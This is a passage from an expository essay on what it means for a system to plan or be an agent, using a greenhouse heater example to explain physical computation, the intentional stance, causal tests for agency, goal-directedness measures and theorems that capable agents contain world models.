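where EV is expected value. The agent should make the change if this number is positive. Pollock distinguishes this from Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which an agent accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold and then stops looking. Pollock's agent will act on any plan that is better than nothing, but it will replace that plan if it finds a better one before it has to act.

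How well this works depends on which changes the agent considers. An agent that considered one step at a time would never fill the greenhouse tank, because filling it gains nothing without the switch. Pollock's rule lets an agent make several changes at once, and he suggests working backwards from goals to find promising ones. He calls these suggestions tentative, and had not yet built a planner that used them.

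### When a physical process computes a plan

It is hard to say what a physical object must do to carry out any of these procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* begins with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's simple mapping account. On this account, an object performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that its physical changes correspond to the computation's steps. A laptop that runs the greenhouse calculation meets this condition because its voltage patterns correspond to numbers such as 0.7 and 0.2.

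On the simple mapping account, a rock also computes. As a rock warms in the sun, it passes through four temperatures. If we match the first and third to 0 and the second and fourth to 1, the rock counts as a device that computes the sequence 0101. Putnam argued in 1988 that this kind of matching works for a very wide range of computations, because an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We could match the rock's states over a few minutes to the steps of the grower's dynamic programming, ending with "fill the tank". If that is enough for computing a plan, then everything computes plans, and we learn nothing about an agent by saying that it does. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, says that opponents of the theory that the mind is a computer use the same kind of argument, and that it depends on the simple mapping account.

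The standard reply is that the match must also hold for states and inputs that did not occur. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, develops this reply in detail. If the grower learned that frost had become impossible, then in the new calculation heating would never be worth the fuel, and a full tank would be worth no more than an empty one. But nothing in the rock corresponds to learning about frost, and its temperature would rise just as before.

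Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough alone. If an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, its states can match those of any finite computation that takes no input, including the steps that did not occur. Requiring the computation to respond to inputs rules out most objects, but some strange cases remain. Imagine a machine that has a dial, records its inputs, and prints zero whatever number it receives. Under a suitable matching, this machine counts as testing whether each number is prime and then printing zero regardless of the result.

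His solution is to require that each component of the computation correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions affect one another as the components do. In the grower's calculation, one region would hold the value of heating in frost and another the value of not heating, and changing either could change the choice. Very few objects have the right structure for a complicated computation.

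In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a reply to Chalmers, Bishop defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited time, every open system implements the "trace" of a program, meaning the sequence of states the program goes through on one run. This may matter for theories of the mind, the subject of his dispute with Chalmers, but it matters less for planning, because a planner is useful only if it would have given different advice in different conditions. A rock whose states match one run of the grower's calculation doesn't help the grower decide what to do if the price of fuel changes.

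Other accounts add different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, under which a physical state must reveal exactly as much about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails this condition because its temperature shows which 0 in the sequence it has reached, whereas the symbol 0 does not. On the "mechanistic" account, a computer is a system whose parts have the function of processing information according to rules, so it can compute incorrectly. If the grower leaves the tank empty because of a multiplication error, the grower has tried to compute the best plan and failed. A purely causal account would imply that the grower had successfully computed something else.

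A calculation can meet all these conditions without being about seedlings, since the same multiplications could help someone place a bet. A calculator can add numbers that stand for nothing in particular, though some philosophers hold that all computation involves representation. But a planner does seem to need representation, because its numbers have to stand for the results of actions it could take.

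### Planners and lookup tables

A lookup table lists an action for every possible input. It could give the same answer as the grower's calculation in every case, even those that never occur, so testing outputs could not distinguish them. On Chalmers's stricter account, the table would still not be performing the grower's calculation, because no part of it would hold the value of heating or of not heating.

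Such a table would also be very large. The greenhouse calculation uses six numbers (the chance of frost, the four survival rates and the cost of fuel). If each number can take 100 values, the table needs 100⁶ rows, or a trillion, whereas dynamic programming needs only a few multiplications and comparisons.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue on these grounds that a table is infeasible in any complex setting. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. A table would need a separate entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals. They argue that a system that chooses well across all of these must encode how each action's value changes with the circumstances, for example that rain makes walking worse. It must therefore contain something that predicts each action's outcome. A table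 can also handle unforeseen inputs only by interpolating between entries, which may work badly if the circumstances interact in unexpected ways.

This is a strong argument against large tables, but it doesn't show that every compact system that chooses well is a planner. The rule "Fill the tank, and heat only in frost" is very short and requires no prediction, yet it is the best policy for a wide range of survival rates and fuel prices. Adlam and colleagues accept that tables can work in relatively simple environments, but it is hard to know when an environment is too complex for any simple rule to work.

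Dynamic programming also makes the contrast less sharp, because it produces a small table that lists what to do in each situation. A grower who pins this table to the greenhouse wall can follow it all winter without planning anything. The grower did the planning when working out the entries, and will have to do it again if the heater changes.

### What deliberation needs from physics

Adlam and colleagues also ask what sort of physical system could compare actions. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate different actions and reliably carry out the best one. To do this, the agent must copy information from the world into its model, and then copy the model to try out each action. Copying is easy in an ordinary computer, but in quantum mechanics it is sometimes impossible.

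A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩ or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so their effect on a combination is the same combination of their effects on its parts. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ to make |0⟩|0⟩ and copies |1⟩ to make |1⟩|1⟩. Given the combination, it must then produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩),

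which also includes terms in |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩. The two results are the same only if α or β is zero. This is the no-cloning theorem, which says that no quantum operation can perfectly copy every unknown state.

A purely quantum agent could instead remove a state from its surroundings, but its model would then describe something that was no longer there. Imperfect copying doesn't help much either. The best method for making two copies of an unknown quantum bit gives each copy a fidelity of 5/6, which is its probability of passing a test for being the original state. The fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies increases, while a random guess would average 1/2.

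Even unlimited perfect copies would not be enough. Adlam and colleagues prove that no quantum operation can always pick out the better of two actions and perform it, because quantum operations are linear. In one example, the agent tries to put a quantum bit into the state |0⟩ by either leaving it alone or flipping it. Leaving it alone would give a fidelity of 0.75, and flipping it 0.25. A circuit that tries both options on spare copies and then acts on the result reaches only about 0.625, which is worse than leaving the bit alone.

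These problems disappear if the agent knows in advance that every state it meets will belong to a particular set of perfectly distinguishable states, called a preferred basis. It can then copy these states freely and choose the best action every time. In everyday life, a preferred basis emerges through decoherence, which happens in large systems and in small ones that constantly interact with their surroundings. Adlam and colleagues conclude that deliberation needs substantial classical resources, and that a quantum computer could simulate an agent only if it had many such resources.

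This conclusion depends partly on their definitions. They define a purely quantum system as one without a preferred basis and treat an agent that knows the basis as effectively classical. They also require the agent to pick the single best action. The circuits they tested did not meet this requirement but still reached an average fidelity of around 2/3, so a purely quantum system might be capable of a cruder form of goal-seeking.

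A system that goes from an input to an action in a single calculation doesn't need to copy anything, so a purely quantum system could do this perfectly. For quantum systems, Adlam and colleagues therefore see a sharp physical difference between reacting and comparing alternatives. They accept that in classical systems the difference is a matter of degree.

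## How to tell whether a system is a planner

Suppose someone replaces the greenhouse's poor thermostat with a perfect one, which switches on the heater in every frost and leaves it off on every mild night. A grower who pays 0.1 for a night's fuel will do the same, since that is the best policy when the tank is full. Only the grower found this policy by comparing the results of different actions. But their records would be identical, so an observer who can't look inside either needs a reason beyond their behavior to call only one a planner.

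### Goals as useful descriptions

Daniel Dennett asks which way of explaining the system works best. An observer who takes the "physical stance" predicts the system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. One who takes the "design stance" predicts that it will do what its designers meant it to do. One who takes the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes this to imply that we can ask only how well a goal-directed description fits a system, because no observer-independent truth settles whether the system is goal-directed.

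*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The second is a game-playing computer, such as the network in the go program AlphaGo that plays at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The third, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

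Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An agent hypothesis gives the system a goal and assumes that it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. A device hypothesis is a rule that leads directly from what the system senses to what it does. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals. D is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

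They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible device rules chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules even without any randomness. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
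|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it led to a balloon that was hard to reach, and a simple rule would rarely get there. The conclusion also depends heavily on the observer's hypotheses. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. "Agent" was a much better explanation than "device" if the observer allowed agents to change goals, but "device" was better if each agent had to keep a single goal.

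The outcome also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs are more probable, one possible device is a general planning program with a goal written into it. So an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of that planning program, however impressive the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for their running time as well. But this penalty doesn't count the time an agent spends planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on agents to compensate.

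*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat a system as an agent, whether or not it really is one. Simple systems like thermostats are therefore worth studying even if they lack something real agents have. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It also questions whether observers can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

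### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the method of Orseau and colleagues. The first is that a goal can't shorten the description of a system that has very few possible behaviours. The greenhouse switch is one such system, since it has only four possible fixed rules: always on, never on, on only in frost and on only in mild weather. The second is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method may classify it as an agent.

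A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues use this contrast to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

To express this in a causal model, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a companion called a mechanism variable, whose value is the ordinary variable's mechanism. In the greenhouse, the mechanism variable for Heat has the value "Tank × Switch", and the value of the one for Switch is a policy such as "on in frost, otherwise off". They also allow arrows between mechanism variables. An arrow from the mechanism of Heat to the mechanism of Switch means that whatever controls the switch would follow a different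 policy if the heater worked differently. These arrows are a deliberate exception to modularity, the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged.

An intervention on an ordinary variable changes what happens on one night, after the policy is already in place. An intervention on a mechanism changes what happens on every night, so a system that learns can adjust to it. Their procedure for finding agents uses both kinds of intervention:

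1. Take any two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the two. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
2. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Cut W off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
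3. Restore W's effects and cut V off from everything V affects. If V's mechanism stops responding, it was adapting because of what V brings about.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

### Rewiring the heater

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The greenhouse provides a numerical example of the same change. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that switching it on chills the greenhouse. In the model, Heat can now take the value −1, for chilling, and its mechanism changes from Tank × Switch to −Tank × Switch. Let the seedlings' chance of surviving a chilled night be 0.05 in frost and 0.6 in mild weather.

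| | Heater warms | Heater chills |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect thermostat | On in frost, survival 0.85 | On in frost, survival 0.475 |
| Grower who knows how the heater is wired | On in frost, survival 0.85 | Never on, survival 0.55 |

By this test only the grower is an agent, because the grower's policy depends on how the heater works and the thermostat's does not. We could not have distinguished the two using any record of ordinary nights.

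The remaining checks identify the grower's goal. If the grower learned that temperature doesn't affect this variety of seedling, the heater would stay off however the electrician had wired it, so heat matters to the grower only as a means. Survival has no effects within the model, and the grower would respond to a change in Survival's mechanism, such as a new variety that does better in the cold. If the switch no longer affected anything, news about the seedlings would not change how the grower used it. Switch is therefore a decision and Survival a utility. A fuel variable, if added to the model, would be another utility, since the grower cares about the cost.

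But a grower who doesn't know about the rewiring will switch on the heater in the next frost, just as the thermostat does, and will probably lose the seedlings. So experimenters have to make their changes in a way that the system could learn about, for example by leaving the heater rewired for many nights.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, whatever the experimenter changes. Real growers make mistakes, so the procedure could miss a grower who responded too little to a small change. Another is that a variable's mechanism adapts because of the variable's effects only if the variable is a decision. This nearly assumes that the definition is right, so the theorem is better evidence that the procedure fits the definition than that the definition is right.

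The procedure can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot share exactly the same utility, it counts them as one agent. It can miss an agent whose action doesn't affect its own utility, even if the agent's policy affects that utility by changing what another agent decides to do.

### Where the system ends

If the thermostat's designers had known that switching on the heater would chill the room, they would have built a thermostat that kept the heater off in cold weather. The thermostat and its designers together would therefore follow a different policy if the heater worked differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent, though not the thermostat alone. They draw the same distinction for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The training process is generally an agent, because it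 would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

Whether a variable is a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the model includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody makes the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it instead leaves out whether the readings are correct, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each answer is reasonable, because somebody chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wanted that thermometer for its readings.

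In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the definition needs someone to divide the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, a division that physical systems don't come with. The reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. A co-author replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution as a thermostat gets it from its designers. He wanted a further notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone having to redesign, retrain or re-evolve them.

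The author also pointed out that repetition can provide the division. Over many nights, the grower's policy is whatever carries over from one night to the next, and tonight's events can change it. This works well for slow learning, but another reader noted that people can change their policy after a single event, perhaps partway through the night. The same reader argued that a mechanism nobody can directly observe or change exists only in the modeller's imagination.

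Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the objection general. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

- A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it.
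- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the causal variables in the model, as Kenton and colleagues accept.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that as its goal. Indeed, a utility function that scores every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour at all.
- A fixed policy that responds to the weather is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy counts.

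Abel and colleagues conclude that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", meaning a set of such choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work.

Whether "the policy" would change if the thermostat's heater cooled the room has no answer until someone specifies which system is under test, which variables matter and when the change takes place. An experiment can then answer the question. This requirement seems to complete the causal definition more than undermine it. People who disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent may agree about the result of every such experiment.

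Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far, because what we want to predict gives us good reason to choose one frame over another. A boundary around the thermostat alone helps us predict what will happen in this greenhouse if an electrician rewires the heater tomorrow, while a boundary that includes the designers helps us predict what kind of thermostat they will make for the new heaters. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames.

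Frame-dependence is a bigger problem for any method meant to start from a physical world not yet divided into parts and list the agents in it. It also weakens any claim to have found *the* goal of a system by watching it, since many utility functions fit the same behaviour. The causal test is less affected by this problem because the investigator can change what the system's actions bring about and observe which changes alter its behaviour.

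### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a score based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The method starts with a causal model, a variable that might be a decision, and a utility function. For each achievable level of expected utility, it finds the most random policy that reaches that level. These policies represent agents with the same goal but different levels of competence. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better the closest-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than a uniformly random guess does.

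For a single decision d with n options, made after observing s, the policies have the form

q(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d given s),

and

MEG = the largest average of log q(d | s) − log(1/n) over all values of β.

The average is over the system's actual behavior. β measures competence. A policy with β = 0 is completely random, and policies with larger β pick the best option more often.

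One example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50. A random guess averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

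MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the system promotes the outcome or prevents it. The neighbour who wants the seedlings dead can therefore score as high for their survival as the grower does.

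Suppose the utility in the greenhouse is survival minus the cost of fuel. With the original heater, the perfect thermostat and the grower both have a MEG score of 0.69, since both follow the one best policy. After the rewiring, if chilling uses as much fuel as heating did, the informed grower still scores 0.69 but the thermostat scores about 0.03. MEG can't distinguish a planner from a well-matched device in a single environment, but we can distinguish them by comparing their scores after a change like this one.

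### Inferring what an agent intends

An action usually has effects that its agent doesn't want, so another problem is to find which effects the agent was aiming at. Compagno and Zennaro propose a way to do this in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (2026). They contrast it with work such as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024), which adds variables for decisions and utilities to the causal model. Compagno and Zennaro think this turns the agent into one more mechanism and hides the difference between a system left alone and one that somebody is acting on.

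An "intentional intervention" uses two copies of the causal model. One represents what would have happened without the agent, and the other what actually happened. Both have the same background conditions, such as the weather. The intervention, written do\*(X\* = f(y)), sets the variable X in the actual copy according to the value y that another variable, Y, has in the copy without the agent. X must be able to affect Y. For example, a person turns on the heater because the room would otherwise be cold. The action depends on an outcome that the person expects and wants to change, but no cause runs backwards in time, because that outcome belongs to the copy without the agent.

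A dependence that the causal model doesn't predict can be evidence of an agent. Suppose weather and heating both affect a room's temperature but not each other. If the data show that the heater's state depends on the weather, either the model is missing an arrow or someone is adjusting the heater in response to the temperature. Compagno and Zennaro prove that an agent who intervenes on one of several causes of a common effect, in order to control that effect, can make those causes statistically dependent. In their simulation with 10,000 observations, weather and heating became dependent only when an agent was added.

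However, the simulated agent didn't make the room cold any less often. Without the agent, weather and heating were two fair coin flips, and the room was cold only when the weather was bad and the heater was off, which is a quarter of the time. The agent's rule was to have the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if not. This warms the room in those cases, but it also turns off the heater on bad days when it would have come on by itself, so the room is still cold a quarter of the time. The method therefore detected an intervention that responds to temperature but doesn't succeed in controlling it. Compagno and Zennaro don't require agents to be rational, so they can accept this result, but it is weak evidence of planning.

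The method also relies heavily on the original model. If a modeller who didn't know about thermostats left out the arrow from Frost to Switch, the thermostat's records would look like the work of an agent. The method would also miss an agent who set the heater exactly as it would have been set anyway, because the data would be the same.

Compagno and Zennaro find an agent's aim by intervening on the effects of its action. Smoking, for example, causes pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs. If people smoke only for pleasure, changing the pleasure will affect how much they smoke, but changing the tar will not. Compagno and Zennaro prove that such experiments can identify the aim when an action has several separate effects and the agent knows the true causal structure. The second condition matters in practice because a smoker who had never heard of tar would ignore it even if they cared about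 their lungs.

### What "it plans" reports

Orseau and colleagues treat "it plans" as a description that an observer may or may not find useful. Kenton and colleagues treat it as a claim about how a system's policy would change if its actions had different effects. But if an agent is a physical system that computes facts about plans, the claim is also about what happens inside the system. Something in it must represent the results of actions it could take, and differences between those results must affect what it does.

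These readings can give different answers about the same system. The description "it wants to win" fits AlphaGo's move-choosing network very well. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would presumably keep playing for more territory until someone retrained it. It is then not an agent by the causal test, even though the goal of winning was a useful guide to its moves under the old rules.

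A system can respond as a planner would without computing a plan. Suppose a thermostat has an extra sensor and a fixed rule that keeps the heater off if switching it on has previously made the room colder. It passes the test with the rewired heater without comparing the predicted results of different actions. Changing something its designers hadn't planned for, such as the kind of seedling or the safety of the fuel, could distinguish it from a planner. An informed grower would adjust to these changes, while the thermostat would carry on as before.

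However, designers could add a rule for each new change. As with the lookup table, this means behavioural tests can't prove that a system compares plans.

A planner can also fail every behavioural test. For example, a grower with both arms in plaster can work out the best policy each night but can't carry it out. To detect this kind of planning without relying on the grower's reports, one would have to find the brain activity that represents a 0.2 chance of survival in frost without heat. If changing that activity to represent 0.9 made the grower prefer to leave the heater off, the grower would be comparing plans.

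## Whether reliable success requires a causal model

A grower with two broken arms can still plan, even if they can't carry out the plan. A thermostat can act well in an ordinary greenhouse without planning, but it is less clear whether any system could keep succeeding without a world model as the heater, the weather and the goal all changed. A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict the results of actions it has not taken.

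### Acting as if one had beliefs

One way to argue from behaviour to beliefs is through a representation theorem. Leonard Savage proved the most famous one. He considered an agent whose ranking of all its possible actions obeys certain axioms of rationality. One axiom rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Savage showed that such an agent chooses as if it assigned probabilities to the possible states of the world and picked the action with the highest expected utility.

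Those probabilities can be badly wrong. A grower who runs the heater on mild nights and turns it off in every frost may satisfy all the axioms, since these choices make sense for someone who wants live seedlings and believes that heat kills them in frost. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent contains anything like beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that one may be able to fit a utility function and a world model even to a policy that picks actions at random, and picking at random requires no knowledge of the world.

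Another theorem comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the paper shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a policy with no randomness in it. Such a policy could take the same action in every state. A heater with its switch stuck in one position follows a policy like this without being a model of the greenhouse.

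### Working out effects from switch points

Choices reveal more about the world if the agent chooses well and an observer can see where its choice changes. Suppose the tank is full but the thermometer has broken, so the grower has to decide from a forecast that gives only the probability of frost, p. A living tray is worth 1 and a night's heating costs c. Let a be the amount by which heating raises the chance of survival in frost, and b the amount on a mild night. The grower does best by heating whenever

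p × a + (1 − p) × b > c.

An observer who doesn't know a or b can work them out by watching. If heating costs 0.3, the grower starts to heat when the probability of frost reaches 5/11. If it costs 0.2, the grower starts at 3/11. At each switch point the two sides are equal:

- 5/11 × a + 6/11 × b = 0.3, so 5a + 6b = 3.3
- 3/11 × a + 8/11 × b = 0.2, so 3a + 8b = 2.2

The only solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.05, which are the true effects of heating in the greenhouse model.

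The observer learns the effects of heating but not the survival rates. If survival in frost were 0.7 with heat and 0.1 without, instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the grower would switch at the same points. The observer also has to know what the grower wants. A grower who valued a tray at 2 and believed that heating raised survival by 0.3 in frost and 0.025 in mild weather would behave the same way.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example of a friendly goal and a false belief producing a bad outcome. A drone delivering a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the customer's address. Someone who saw only the landing could not tell whether the drone had a bad goal or a bad map.

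### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general result about what an observer can recover in this way. Their theorem does not quite cover the grower. It assumes that the utility function stays fixed, but the price of fuel changed in the example. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. A gambler who bets on whether the seedlings will be alive in the morning fits better. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays nothing, and neither affects the seedlings.

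The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- An experimenter can change any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value or swapping yes and no. The experimenter can also choose between such changes at random, with any probabilities.
- The agent knows what change the experimenter has made, but cannot practise afterwards.
- After every such change, the agent's regret is at most δ. Regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy.
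- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.

Given these assumptions, an observer who knows the variables and the utility function can use the agent's decisions alone to work out a causal model of every variable that influences the utility. If δ is zero, the causal graph and all the probabilities are exactly right, except in rare coincidences. For example, if a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average, changing that variable might never change the best decision.

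To see how the recovery works, suppose the experimenter makes the night frosty and keeps the heater off. The gambler, who knows the greenhouse well, bets that the seedlings will die. The experimenter then announces that, with probability r, an assistant will replace the tray with a living one just before morning. If s is the unknown chance of survival without the assistant, the chance of finding a living tray is r + (1 − r) × s, and the gambler should switch to betting on life when this passes 0.5. If the switch comes at r = 0.375, then

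0.375 + 0.625 × s = 0.5,

so s = 0.2. The experimenter can find the other three survival rates in the same way.

The observer can then work out what turns the heater on. If the experimenter makes the night frosty but lets the thermostat control the heater, the gambler's bets imply a survival rate of 0.74. Survival in frost is 0.8 with heat and 0.2 without, so the thermostat must turn on the heater on 90% of frosty nights. When the experimenter sets the heater by hand, the bets imply that half of nights are frosty whether the heater is on or off. So the weather affects the heater, but the heater doesn't affect the weather. The gambler has only bet on seedlings, and need not have observed either the weather or the heater.

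When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. A gambler with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between r = 0.34 and r = 0.41, so the observer would estimate the survival rate at between 0.16 and 0.24. The observer can also miss weak causal links altogether. Heating raises survival on mild nights only from 0.9 to 0.95, so an observer of this gambler could not be sure that it had any effect on those nights. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

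The theorem limits what an agent can learn from records. A learner that had seen only the identical records of the two greenhouses would have to treat both alike, so it would do worse than it could in at least one. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that any method for adapting reliably to new conditions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery, so the method's data and assumptions together must be enough to determine what causes what.

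According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, as the grower's do. The 2026 paper is about what an agent must remember when it isn't told how the environment has changed and has to infer this from its own history.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if the environment stays the same and the goals change. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always observes the current state and can reach any state from any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time.

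A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

The world model in this theorem is a set of estimates of P(next state | state, action). These are facts about one-step plans, and a planner can combine them to predict the results of longer ones. If p is the true probability of some transition, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

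√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the true probability p is 0.8, the estimate from an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101 is off by at most 0.06. The bound is nearly the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals up to depth 1,001. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If p = 0.001, the first agent's estimate could be off by almost five times the true probability.

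The observer gets these estimates by having the agent choose between incompatible goals. Suppose a greenhouse gets a fresh tray every evening. The agent succeeds if it raises a green flag now and at most r trays survive the next ten heated frosty nights, or if it raises a red flag now and more than r survive. The agent can't influence the count, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative, and the flag shows which one it chose.

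With a survival rate of 0.8, the chance that at most seven trays survive is 0.32, and the chance that at most eight do is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore raises the red flag for every r up to 7 and the green flag from r = 8. The procedure subtracts a half from the switch point and divides by the number of nights, which gives an estimate of 0.75. With 100 nights, the switch comes at r = 80, and the estimate is 0.795.

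Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability by watching an agent succeed, even perfectly, at goals it must achieve with its next action. To keep tonight's seedlings alive, an agent needs to know only that heating is better than not heating, and it will make the same choice whether heating saves 30% of trays or 80%. The gambler also makes only one decision, but the experimenter can mix in an assistant who acts with a known probability, and the observer can measure the unknown probabilities against the known one. In the flag example, the observer can measure them against the number of trays.

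Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in random simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, training ten agents for each amount, and recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' policies. The average errors included these:

| Maximum depth of the goals | After 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
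|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average. But since these agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan, the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would also contain one.

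The two theorems recover different kinds of knowledge. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can know exactly how likely each next state is without knowing which variable causes the other. It can then plan perfectly until someone intervenes on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

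Whether the knowledge needed for new goals counts as a causal model depends on the definition. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, call a model causal if it distinguishes an agent's interventions from its observations. Estimates of what follows each action meet that standard, although they may not determine a causal graph.

### Information in the policy and models in the agent

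In the switch-point example, the observer solves the two equations. The grower might just follow a rule printed on a card: heat when the probability of frost is above (c − 0.05)/0.55. This rule gives switch points of 5/11 and 3/11, so the observer would recover the same effects of 0.6 and 0.05. But the grower needn't know what heating does, or even that the numbers relate to seedlings.

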